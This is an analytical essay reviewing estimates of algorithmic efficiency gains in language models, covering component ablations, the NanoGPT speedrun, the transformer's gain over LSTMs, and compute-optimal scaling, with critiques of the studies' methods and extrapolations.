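Studies of algorithmic progress usually assume that gains multiply, so that a 2× improvement and a 3× improvement together give 6×. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer" that reverts the activation function, normalization, positional encoding and learning-rate schedule together. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern transformer would be 3.55× more efficient, but the measured gain was 1.33×.

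They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the main type of recurrent network before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains, including the step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer, predicts a 21.7× gain, but the measured gain was 7.9×. This adds little independent confirmation, because the prediction is about 2.7 times too high in both comparisons, as one would expect if the whole discrepancy came from the four components they reverted.

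The size of the discrepancy is also uncertain. The 1.33× and 7.9× come from curves fitted to models of many sizes. In a footnote, Gundlach and colleagues report that individual training runs give 2.7× and 5.9× instead. If the joint gain of the four components is 2.7×, multiplying their separate gains overstates it by only about 30%.

One explanation for the discrepancy is that components depend on each other. An old component may do badly among new ones but adequately among others of its own generation, just as a Ford Model T engine might run much worse in a modern car than in its original one. Removing one component at a time would then exaggerate what each is worth. For example, Adam helps transformers, yet most of the best LSTMs used SGD or another optimizer instead.

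Single ablations could also understate the gains. If two components solve the same problem, removing either one does little harm because the other still solves it, and only removing both shows their full effect. The Retro Transformer result suggests that poor fit between old and new parts outweighed any such overlap in this case.

To calculate their historical totals, Gundlach and colleagues shrink the separate gains by multiplying their logarithms by the same factor, chosen so that the product of the gains matches the joint measurement. The table shows the results of this rule for the four largest changes in the Retro Transformer, using both versions of the joint gain.

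| Change | Measured alone | If the joint gain is 2.7× | If the joint gain is 1.33× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each block | 1.87× | 1.63× | 1.15× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.44× | 1.33× | 1.09× |
| SwiGLU | 1.17× | 1.13× | 1.04× |
| RMSNorm | 1.09× | 1.07× | 1.02× |

This correction affects any distribution built from single ablations. On a logarithmic scale, it shrinks both the average gain and the spread to 78% of their original size if the joint gain is 2.7×, or to 22% if it is 1.33×. A very large gain then lies at least 1.3 times as many standard deviations from the ordinary gains in the first case, and at least 4.4 times as many in the second. The correction changes totals even more. Twenty innovations worth 1.4× each would multiply to about 840× without it, but to only about 200× in the first case and 4.5× in the second.

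Shrinking every gain in proportion is a convention, since one component may cause most of the discrepancy. Four components that can each be old or new give 16 combinations. If all 16 were trained, each component's contribution could be averaged over every order in which the components might be added, as Erdil and Besiroglu did to divide up accuracy gains. This would give each component a fair share of the joint gain.

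### Gains measured one on top of another

Measuring each improvement on top of all earlier ones also avoids the problem, because the gains then necessarily multiply to the true total. The NanoGPT speedrun produces measurements of this kind. It is a public contest to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the first ten records, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 7.8 minutes. The last column of the table is the ratio of each record time to the next.

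| New record | Change | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 31.4 minutes | Tuned learning rate and rotary encoding | 1.43× |
| 24.9 minutes | Muon, a new optimizer | 1.26× |
| 22.3 minutes | Improvements to Muon | 1.12× |
| 15.2 minutes | Four changes, mostly to the architecture | 1.47× |
| 13.1 minutes | Spreading Muon's extra work across chips | 1.16× |
| 12.0 minutes | Newer version of the PyTorch software | 1.09× |
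| 10.8 minutes | Separate parameters for reading and predicting tokens | 1.11× |
| 8.2 minutes | Extra skip connections and two smaller changes | 1.32× |
| 7.8 minutes | 16-bit number format | 1.05× |

The median is 1.16×, almost the same as in the ablations, and again no gain reaches 2×. But the contest measures time rather than operations, so some records don't reflect compute-equivalent gains as defined here. At least three of the nine (spreading Muon's work, the PyTorch upgrade and the 16-bit format) came from using the chips better.

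In the contest, the size of a gain also depends on how people package their changes. The largest speed-up, 1.47×, combines four changes. If they contributed equally, each gave a 1.10× speed-up, and submitting them separately would have produced four small gains instead of one fairly large one.

Later gains are smaller. *Aster* (2026) reports that its AI system for automated scientific discovery cut the record from 96.8 seconds to 95.2, a gain of 1.6%. The two earlier contributions from AI systems were gains of 0.9% and 1.3%. Aster's gain came from faster low-level code, so it too may have saved time without improving the learning algorithm. Because the contest accepts gains this small, it covers minor improvements more fully than research papers do, but like them it leaves out changes that made training slower.

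### Components that need scale

Sanderson and colleagues asked whether language models could keep improving if governments cut off access to more compute. They compared each advance with its predecessor at a baseline level of compute and at a higher one. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at both levels, and compute-dependent if it helps little or not at all at the baseline but a lot at the higher level.

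Most of the advances that Sanderson and colleagues classify as compute-dependent alter attention, which lets each token in a transformer draw on the others. The computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length. Sparse attention reduces it by letting each token draw on only some of the earlier ones. Multi-query attention stores less information about earlier tokens, which makes text generation much faster. Sanderson and colleagues classify layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention as compute-independent. FlashAttention performs the same attention calculation in an order that suits the chip's memory.

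The initial estimates of the gains came from published papers, often through rough arithmetic. The estimate for rotary encoding was 1.7×, the ratio of the 110 million parameters of BERT, an older language model, to the 65 million of a similar model with rotary encoding that trained for the same number of steps. The estimate for sparse attention was 4.8×, from multiplying a halving in model size by a 2.4-fold reduction in time per step. Smaller models already take less time per step, so this probably counts the difference in size twice.

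They then tested the components in nanoGPT, a small open-source version of GPT-2, at about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Every version trained for 50,000 steps. The gain is 50,000 divided by the number of steps the altered model needed to reach the plain model's final loss. When an altered model never reached that loss, they compared the two models at the altered model's best loss.

| Added to the plain model | Estimate from papers | About 50M parameters | About 110M parameters |
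|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.67× | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.7× | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | 1× | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | – | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 1× | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 4.8–7× | 0.52× | 0.96× |

FlashAttention cannot change what a model learns per step, because it calculates the same result in a different order. Its measured gain of 1.06× is therefore probably noise, and gives a rough idea of the random error in the other figures. FlashAttention did shorten training, from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger one.

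The experiment only weakly supports dividing the components into compute-dependent and compute-independent groups. Of the three supposedly compute-independent components, layer normalization and rotary encoding lost much of their benefit when the model roughly doubled in size, and FlashAttention had almost no benefit to begin with. The combined gain from all three fell by about half on a logarithmic scale. Multi-query and sparse attention improved with size, as Sanderson and colleagues expected, but neither showed a benefit.

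Those last two figures also conflict with the losses in the same table. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418 and multi-query attention 3.535, both lower than the plain model's best of 3.542. Under the paper's rule, both should have gains of at least 1×, so either the losses or the gains must be wrong. Counting steps also leaves out the fact that sparse attention needs less arithmetic per step.

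The separate gains from the three components multiply to 3.65× in the smaller model and 1.92× in the larger one, and the measured joint gains are about 5% and 6% lower. Sanderson and colleagues take the strong joint result as a sign that the components reinforce each other, but that would require joint gains above these products. The shortfall is within the noise and far smaller than the Retro Transformer's. Part of the difference may be because Sanderson and colleagues added new parts to an old model instead of putting old parts into a modern one.

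Estimates of the gain from rotary encoding range from 1.1× to 1.87× across the two experiments and the earlier literature. The estimates for this one component span almost the whole range in Gundlach and colleagues' sample, so a distribution fitted to single ablations partly describes differences between experiments.

### Mixture-of-experts, tokenizers and data

Some important innovations are hard to test in a tiny model, so researchers rely on other people's results. The most disputed of these innovations is mixture-of-experts, a design that splits parts of the network into many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. This lets the model have far more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token.

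Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from mixture-of-experts at no more than 2×. The studies they cite range from one that found slightly under 2× in image models to one in which mixture-of-experts models needed about twice the compute to approach an ordinary model. Sanderson and colleagues estimate 7× to 11×. The upper figure is the chip-hours of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B divided by those of DeepSeek-V3, a comparable model, so it also reflects every other difference between the two. Forethought cites two later scaling studies, one that found 7× at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both, the gain rises with compute. A 2× gain would be only slightly larger than the other component gains in the sample, while a 20× gain would be more than ten times the largest of them.

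For tokenizers, which split text into the pieces that a model reads, Gundlach and colleagues use a study in which an inefficient tokenizer raised training cost by 68%. They consider the resulting 1.68× gain highly uncertain because perplexity depends on the tokenizer, so it can't be used to compare two tokenizers fairly. For data selection, they use a gain of at most 3×, based on a comparison of training datasets in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency. The researchers who made that comparison claim 10× for their own dataset.

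Multiplying the joint gain of 7.9× by 2× for mixture-of-experts, 3× for data and 1.6× for tokenizers gives about 76×. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithms have brought less than 100× at small scale, compared with Ho and colleagues' 22,000×. They attribute most of the difference to the transformer and compute-optimal scaling, whose gains grow with compute. Even 76× may be too high for the innovations it covers, because the gains did not multiply in Gundlach and colleagues' own experiment.

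*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han, found much larger gains from data than from model design. They took one published model recipe and one public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, varying the model size to find the best use of each budget. They compared the models on ten fairly easy question-answering tests, because loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text. At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, and switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data reduced it by a factor of 12.

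Here too, changing both recipe and data saved only about 15×, or 1.57× a year, although the separate savings multiply to 44×. Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores across the 49 combinations. A good fit across the whole grid can still leave a large shortfall in the one corner that combines the newest recipe with the newest data. Patel and Han also trained each combination only once.

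The yearly list of recipes and datasets is less selective than a list of famous components, and not every entry was an improvement. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes patents and legal opinions, did worse than the 2019 collection on these tests. The GPT-NeoX recipe did worse than GPT-2's at the largest budget, though both results rely on extrapolation. A sample of ordinary gains should include some below 1×, at least on a single test.

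The 12× gain from data may also not carry over to large models. Patel and Han suspect that small models benefit more from careful data selection because they have little capacity to waste, whereas large ones can learn from almost anything. Forethought cites a paper claiming that filtering helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all.

### Small models and successful ideas

Gundlach and colleagues' ablations use about seven orders of magnitude less compute than the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP they take as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. They argue that the component gains are still the same at every scale, because loss falls at nearly the same rate with compute in the modern and Retro transformers, with fitted exponents of 0.093 and 0.089. But if both curves held, each tenfold increase in compute would raise the joint gain by about 11%, and a gain of 1.33× at 10¹⁵ FLOP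 would reach about 2.7× at 10²².

A compute-equivalent gain can also fail to measure a component's main value. Patel and Han argue that model research has mattered most by making large training runs possible, since long runs on many chips tend to become unstable or run out of memory. For example, moving normalization to the start of each block gives a 1.87× gain in a tiny model that trains adequately either way. But if a very large run failed without this change, the compute the old method needs to match the result would be undefined.

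The choice of components introduces another bias. Gundlach and colleagues tested ideas that were already standard or had once been, so their sample leaves out failed ideas and many small adjustments that nobody published separately. Both omissions make typical gains look larger than they are. The sample also leaves out secret improvements of unknown size at leading companies.

The modern baseline also favours newer components. Researchers have spent years tuning the settings of current transformers, but the experiments retuned only the learning rate after each swap. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that undiscovered "golden" settings for older methods could shrink the gains they measured. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho is reluctant to rely heavily on this one paper and would like similar experiments at larger scales, with better data and later stages of training.

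## How far the transformer stands out

No single component in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations reached a 2× gain. The transformer is the most likely exception to this pattern of small gains. Estimates of its compute-equivalent gain over older designs range from 7× to 352×, mostly because researchers compared different things and assumed different amounts of compute.

### What the transformer replaced

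Before 2017, most language models and translation systems were recurrent networks, which carry a running summary of the text from each token to the next. Each step has to wait for the one before, so these networks make poor use of chips that can do thousands of calculations at once. A transformer uses attention to relate all the tokens to each other in a fixed number of steps. Sanderson and colleagues classify it as compute-dependent because they expect attention's computational overhead to outweigh its benefit in small models.

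The transformer's designers first tested it on translation. The standard measure is BLEU, which scores a machine translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with human translations. The leading recurrent system was Google's GNMT, from 2016, which used eight layers of LSTM units to read the source sentence and eight more to write the translation, according to *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019). In May 2017, *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017) introduced ConvS2S, which processes words in overlapping windows. It scored 40.5 on English-to-French translation, against 39.0 for GNMT trained in the same way. A month later, the larger of two transformers in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) scored 41.0 with less than a quarter of the training computation of the previous best single model.

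### Gains measured on translation

The 61-fold saving that Hernandez and Brown found in translation compares the transformer with Seq2Seq, a recurrent system from 2014. Against GNMT, a strong recurrent system from 2016, the year before the transformer, the saving is 9×. Much of the 61× therefore probably reflects progress that recurrent networks had already made by 2016.

Sanderson and colleagues get 20× to 50× by dividing training compute figures from *Attention Is All You Need*. Both ends of the range have problems. For the lower end, they divide 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which they describe as the training compute of the best earlier English-to-French model, by the smaller transformer's 3.3 × 10¹⁸. But the larger transformer used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and if that was less than a quarter of the earlier model's compute, the earlier model must have used more than 9.2 × 10¹⁹. The 7.7 × 10¹⁹ figure probably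 belongs to a different task.

The upper end, 50×, comes from comparing the larger transformer with a ConvS2S ensemble that took 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP to train. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained models. Ensembling raised ConvS2S's score from 40.5 to 41.4 but multiplied its training compute, so part of the 50× is due to the inefficiency of ensembles.

The training compute figures are also rough. "Attention Is All You Need" estimated them by multiplying training time by the number of chips and an assumed speed per chip. This method overstates the arithmetic needed by a network that leaves its chips idle, so it favours designs that keep them busy.

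Recurrent networks also improved after 2016. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018) presents RNMT+, a recurrent system with updated techniques that scored slightly higher than the large transformer, with about as many parameters and fewer operations per forward pass (one run through the network without training). Both systems beat GNMT by about two BLEU points. This suggests that some of the transformer's lead over GNMT came from techniques that also work in recurrent networks. The comparison doesn't give a compute-equivalent gain, because total training compute also depends on how long each system trained.

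### A transformer term in the regression

Ho and colleagues estimated the gain for language models by adding a term to their regression. Their data included 103 transformers and 127 models of other designs. N_eff and D_eff are the effective parameters and data, which grow each year as algorithms improve:

L = σ(γ) × (A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β) for transformers

L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β for all other models

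The sigmoid σ keeps the factor between 0 and 1, which makes the equation easier to fit but means it can only assign transformers a lower loss than other models. In the published fit, γ is 2.91, so the factor is 0.948 and a transformer's loss is about 5% lower than that of another model with the same date, parameters and data.

To convert this into compute, they predicted the loss of a transformer and of another model with the same N and D. They then calculated how far N and D could shrink before the difference in loss disappeared, and used C ≈ 6ND to turn the result into a ratio of training compute. They repeated this for 100 resamples of the data.

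| Version | Reduction in loss | Gain at 10²² FLOP | Gain at 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint (95% intervals) | 4.6% (3.0–7.0%) | 6.6× (3.2–28.2×) | 7.2× (3.3–45.7×) |
| Published (90% intervals) | 5.4% (3.8–6.9%) | 8.4× (4.2–19.5×) | 9.6× (4.3–34.5×) |

The usually quoted estimates are for 10²⁵ FLOP, which Ho and colleagues take as the compute budget of a frontier model. The published version's conclusion still gives the preprint's interval of 3× to 46×.

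### How 5% of the loss becomes a factor of ten

The loss reduction is fairly certain. In the published version, the upper end of its interval is less than twice the lower end, while the upper end of the interval for the gain is eight times the lower. The difference arises because loss falls so slowly with compute. If loss is proportional to C^(−k), lowering it by a share r is worth a compute-equivalent gain of

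gain = (1 − r)^(−1/k)

The table applies the formula to the published estimate of the loss reduction and to both ends of its interval.

| Exponent k | 3.8% lower loss | 5.4% lower loss | 6.9% lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.2× | 3.0× | 4.2× |
| 0.025 | 4.7× | 9.2× | 17× |
| 0.016 | 11× | 32× | 87× |

Ho and colleagues' rule of thumb, that loss falls roughly as compute to the power −1/20, corresponds to the first row and gives a gain of 3×. Their estimate is higher because extra compute must be split between parameters and data. With the best split, the exponent for compute is αβ/(α + β), which is smaller than either α or β. The preprint's main coefficients, 0.068 and 0.040, give an exponent of 0.025, and the second row matches the reported gains well. The last row uses the published coefficients of the equation with the transformer term, 0.117 and 0.018. These come from a single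 fit to the full data, whereas the 9.6× is a median over resamples. Lowering the exponent by less than 0.01 can therefore raise the gain from about 9× to more than 30×.

The coefficients show another sign of instability. Some of the yearly progress in the main fit should be due to the transformer, so adding a term for the transformer should slow the remaining trend. The published coefficients instead imply that the trend speeds up, with the halving time falling from about 6.6 months to about 3.4 months. The data seem too noisy to separate the transformer's contribution from other changes in the same years.

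Ho and colleagues also added the term to their other equations. Most gave similar gains, but three gave notably larger ones. Ho and colleagues did not control for context length, and transformers may use long contexts better than recurrent networks do. A test with more than 1,000 tokens of context might therefore show a larger gain.

The equation also fixes the transformer's advantage at the same percentage of loss for every model size, so the gain is nearly constant, rising only from 8.4× to 9.6× when compute grows a thousandfold. The equation therefore can't show whether transformers pull further ahead as models grow.

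### Scaling runs with LSTMs and transformers

Gundlach and colleagues looked for such a widening lead by training both designs at many sizes, from 1.6 to 29 million parameters for the transformers and from 1.6 to 20.5 million for the LSTMs. They trained every model on the same web text and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They then subtracted an estimated irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute.

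| Model | Exponent | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |
| Transformer with pre-2018 components | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| LSTM with one layer | 0.067 | 39.7 |

For the modern transformer, reducible loss is 86.2 × C^(−0.093). The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a total loss of 5.3, the easy target of the ablations, and 29 times as much to reach a harder target of 4.4. So the transformer was well ahead even in models far smaller than any in practical use. This goes against the idea that its benefits appear only in large models, although its lead grows with scale.

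The 29× figure may already involve some extrapolation. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and 40 training tokens per parameter, so it used about 10¹⁷ FLOP by the formula C ≈ 6ND. The fitted LSTM curve reaches a loss of 4.4 only at about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

### Why a different exponent makes the gain grow

When two methods have the same exponent, their loss curves are parallel on a logarithmic plot, and one method saves the same factor of compute at every scale. When the exponents differ, the saving itself becomes a power of compute:

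gain ∝ C^(a_new/a_old − 1)

Suppose an old method's reducible loss is proportional to C^(−0.06), where C is compute, and a new method's to C^(−0.09), and that they perform equally well with one unit of compute. With 100 units, the new method lowers its reducible loss by a factor of 100^0.09. The old method needs 100^1.5, or 1,000, units to do the same, so the gain is 10×. The gain is 100× with 10,000 units and 1,000× with a million.

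With the fitted exponents of 0.093 and 0.067, every tenfold increase in a transformer's compute multiplies its lead over the LSTM by about 2.4. Gundlach and colleagues used their curves to estimate the gain at the compute budgets of notable models, and got about 77× for a 2017 budget. For a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, they estimate a gain of 352× from the LSTM to an early transformer that splits its budget according to the 2020 scaling rule.

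Gundlach and colleagues present the 77× as only slightly above earlier estimates, including a 60× gain that they attribute to Ho and colleagues. But Ho and colleagues quote that figure from Hernandez and Brown, who calculated it for translation. Ho and colleagues' own estimate for language models is 9.6×, about an eighth of 77×. The other estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, 20× to 50× from Sanderson and colleagues, also comes from translation, so neither it nor the 60× is an independent check on the gain in language modelling.

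### How far to trust the extrapolation

The 2023 budget is around 100,000 times the compute of the largest training run in the experiment, and an LSTM that matched a transformer with that budget would need even more compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much their total gain from all algorithms, 3,360×, depends on the gap between the two exponents. They widened and narrowed the gap by 25% while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP as measured, and the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they kept the coefficients of the curves fixed instead, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The second test is less informative because it also changes the losses they measured.

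The gap between the exponents is 0.026, and their statistical error is at most 0.001. Gundlach and colleagues expect most of the uncertainty to come from tuning, the training text and the estimate of irreducible loss, though varying that last estimate between 1.6 and 2.2 had comparatively little effect. They also cite conflicting evidence on the gap. In a study of speech models, transformers also had a steeper curve than LSTMs, but other studies found little difference in exponents between designs.

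The choice of LSTM also matters. Gundlach and colleagues gave the LSTM a single layer at every size, while their transformers gained layers as they grew wider. The largest LSTM had a width of 384 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the table that stores a vector for each token took up about 19.3 million of its 20.5 million parameters. Enlarging the LSTM therefore mostly enlarged this table, whereas the largest transformer had 16 layers, which held more than half of its parameters. A single-layer LSTM may scale badly because it is so shallow, even if recurrent networks in general scale better.

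Gundlach and colleagues checked their one-layer baseline by training two-layer LSTMs, which performed worse at every size and had a lower exponent. They also cite earlier work in which one-layer LSTMs were competitive at around 10 million parameters. This evidence supports the baseline for small models but is weaker for models many thousands of times larger, since GNMT used eight-layer stacks with 1,024 LSTM units per layer and extra connections that skip layers. They acknowledge that they found very little literature on scaling LSTMs and that thorough tuning at every size might improve how LSTMs scale.

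Other choices in the set-up could shift the result in either direction. Removing dropout, which was part of the recommended LSTM recipe, lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9, so the baseline is stronger than a faithful copy of the old recipe would be. But the LSTM's errors were backpropagated through only 32 tokens, while the transformer learned from sequences of 128. Even 128 tokens is very short for a transformer, and longer sequences would probably have favoured it.

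The evidence that the transformer's lead grows is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular size of that lead. The measured gain of roughly 8× at small scale is well supported, and a gain of several tens of times at 2017 budgets is plausible. The 352× figure depends on an LSTM recipe that nobody would have chosen for a model that size.

### Rebuilding the total gain

Gundlach and colleagues combined their estimates to reconstruct how much algorithms had improved since the LSTM by 2023. Their total of 3,360× consists of three factors:

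- 352× from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer
- 3.7× from compute-optimal scaling
- 2.6× from everything else they counted, which is about the 2× they allow for mixture-of-experts times the 1.33× joint gain of the four later components

On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total, and the transformer and compute-optimal scaling together for 88%. The 88% depends on what the third factor contains. Gundlach and colleagues left out better data and tokenizers because the estimates were too uncertain. Including those estimates (3× and 1.68×) would lower the share to about 74%, and also replacing the 1.33× with the 2.7× from individual training runs would lower it to about 69%.

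The reconstructed total is smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000× by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap to possible errors in the exponents and to improvements they did not count. The rough agreement is weak support for either number, since both ranges span several orders of magnitude. The two totals also cover different periods. Ho and colleagues' figure runs from 2014 to 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues treat it as beginning in 2012.

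The same reconstruction gives a much smaller total for small models. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms would have brought only about a 20× gain, less than the 32× that Moore's law gives over ten years.

### Progress measured from a moving distance

If the gain depends on scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method serves as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use the same recipe with a larger compute budget each year. Their compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at 2× relative to an ordinary transformer, so 63% and zero are both correct measurements of their annual rate of progress.

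*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time to the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM, which probably overstates the transformer's share. Ho and colleagues fit one equation to all the models rather than comparing each new model with an LSTM of equal loss, so a steeper curve for transformers could affect the shared scaling exponent, the yearly terms, or both. They also tried equations whose exponents could differ between designs or change over time. These predicted held-out models about as well as the main equation, explaining 88% to 91% of the variation in loss. The data therefore do not distinguish steady yearly progress from a one-time change in how loss falls with compute.

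The distinction matters most for forecasts. Gains that come from using an existing method at larger scale stop when compute stops growing, even if researchers stay just as productive. They also cannot help someone whose budget is too small to reach that scale.

### The test for a break

If the transformer changed the pace of progress, the trend in published language models should bend around the time it appeared. Ho and colleagues tested for this by letting the halving time differ before and after a cutoff, trying the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but the difference was very pronounced only for 2017 and usually marginal for the others. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and noted that their method could miss a smaller one.

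The timing of the 2017 result doesn't fit an effect of the transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* appeared in June 2017, and the earliest transformer in the data that was built only to predict text dates from 2018. A bend caused by transformers should show up most clearly at the 2018 cutoff, where the difference was small. The data include few models from before 2017, so a handful of unusual ones could easily produce a slow early trend. Testing five cutoffs also raises the chance that one of them looks striking by luck. If five independent tests each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 23%. These tests share most of their data, so the true figure would be lower.

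The test is also poorly suited to detecting a one-time gain from the transformer, because it compares the slopes on either side. A sudden 10× improvement would raise the trend without making it steeper afterwards, whereas a gain that grew with scale would make the later slope steeper.

Ho and colleagues also considered whether the transformer was so pivotal that later advances mattered less. They were unconvinced because progress did not clearly slow after 2018 and may have sped up slightly. But under Gundlach and colleagues' account, measured progress could have stayed fast even if later inventions were minor, because bigger budgets kept increasing the transformer's lead.

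### The transformer against three yardsticks

Individual transformers are not outliers relative to the equation's residuals. At a loss of 3, a 5.4% reduction is 0.16, while the equation typically misses a model's true loss by about 0.22. A typical transformer is thus less than one standard deviation better than a comparable model of another design, an advantage too small to show in a single published result. The average advantage is much more certain. With 103 models in one group and 127 in the other, random errors would shift the difference between the averages by only about 0.03, so the observed gap is more than five times its standard error.

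The number of years of progress that the transformer's gain represents depends on how fast progress was before it. The table converts each estimate to years using two halving times. The first is 7.5 months, Ho and colleagues' pooled estimate for the whole period. The second is 24 months, a hypothetical value in case progress was much slower before 2017.

| Estimate | Gain | Years of progress at 7.5 months per halving | Years of progress at 24 months per halving |
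|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, preprint | 7.2× | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, easy target | 7.9× | 1.9 | 6.0 |
| Hernandez and Brown, against GNMT | 9× | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, published | 9.6× | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| Sanderson and colleagues | 20–50× | 2.7–3.5 | 8.6–11.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, harder target | 29× | 3.0 | 9.7 |
| Hernandez and Brown, against Seq2Seq | 61× | 3.7 | 11.9 |
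| Gundlach and colleagues, 2017 budget | 77× | 3.9 | 12.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 budget | 352× | 5.3 | 16.9 |

At the faster rate, no estimate comes near the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a substantial jump. Ho and colleagues themselves convert the transformer's gain to nearly two years of progress, or 20% of the logarithmic gain over nine years in the preprint and 23% in the published version. At the slower rate, several of the larger estimates exceed ten years. The last row should not count as a jump at either rate, because the lead reached 352× only after six more years of growing budgets. On the available evidence, the transformer equaled a few years of ordinary progress, but the rate before 2017 is too uncertain to rule out a substantial jump.

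The transformer looks far more exceptional when compared with other innovations. On a logarithmic scale, 9.6× is about eight standard deviations above the average of the seven component gains in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations, and even 4.3×, the low end of Ho and colleagues' published interval, is about five above it. Seven small gains provide little evidence of how often large ones occur, so these distances cannot be converted into reliable probabilities. The transformer would also stand out less if the highest estimates for mixture-of-experts, up to 20×, were right, because mixture-of-experts would then match the transformer's gain in most of the estimates above.

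The comparison also sets a complete design against single components. A transformer combines attention with ideas from earlier networks, such as connections that skip layers, and its designers chose an optimizer and learning-rate schedule to suit it. Gundlach and colleagues' ablations count such changes one at a time. Six changes worth 1.46× each would multiply to about 9.6×, and none of them would look unusual next to the gains from normalization or rotary encoding. Results from RNMT+ suggest that some of the gain came from separable techniques, at least in translation. It is harder to explain in this way why the gain grows with scale, because the four later components that Gundlach and colleagues reverted together barely changed the exponent, while replacing the LSTM changed it by more than a third.

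## How far compute-optimal scaling stands out

Compute-optimal scaling is the other innovation people usually name alongside the transformer. It keeps the architecture and changes only how training compute is split between parameters and training tokens. Published estimates of its compute-equivalent gain range from 1.75× to 4×. These estimates depend on a fitted formula, and for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, correcting the fit lowers the gain from 3.0× to 1.6×.

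### Two rules for one budget

Training compute C is roughly 6ND, so with a fixed budget, a developer who wants more parameters N must train on fewer tokens D. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) advised training very large models on relatively little data and stopping well before the loss levels off. Under its rule, the best N grows as C^0.73 and the best D as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times as much text.

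Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They found that parameters and training tokens should grow at about the same rate, roughly as C^0.5, where C is training compute. With ten times the compute, a model should therefore have about 3.2 times the parameters and train on about 3.2 times the tokens. The usual rule of thumb from this work is 20 tokens per parameter.

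Hoffmann and colleagues tested compute-optimal scaling at large scale with one model, Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens), which used about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens). Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad set of exams, against Gopher's 60.0%, and had a lower perplexity on WikiText-103 (7.16 against 7.75). Chinchilla also used a newer optimizer and a slightly different tokenizer, and Hoffmann and colleagues warn that its larger training set may have contained more of the test text.

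### Why the first rule was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule explained why their result differed from that of Kaplan and colleagues, who had used one long schedule for every run. The learning rate had therefore barely begun to fall when Kaplan and colleagues measured the smaller budgets. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by reproducing the old result and then making corrections one at a time. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters. The exponents here are for RefinedWeb, one of their two text datasets.

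| Set-up | Exponent of N | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Final layer counted in the compute | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup matched to model size | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning rate decays over each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer tuned for each size, no decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The uncounted final layer turns the network's output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates the compute of the larger models by about 10% and that of the smallest by about 90%. The small models then appear to be smaller and need less compute than they do, so the best model size seems to rise steeply with compute.

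Warmup is the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate rises to its full value. Kaplan and colleagues fixed it at 3,000 steps, about 1.6 billion tokens. That is longer than the best training run for many small models, so those models needed extra tokens to finish warmup. Each step also processed about half a million tokens, so the best runs at small budgets had only a few hundred steps, probably too few. All these errors are worst for small models, from which Kaplan and colleagues extrapolated. The learning rate schedule was the suspected cause, but letting the rate decay moved the exponent by only 0.03.

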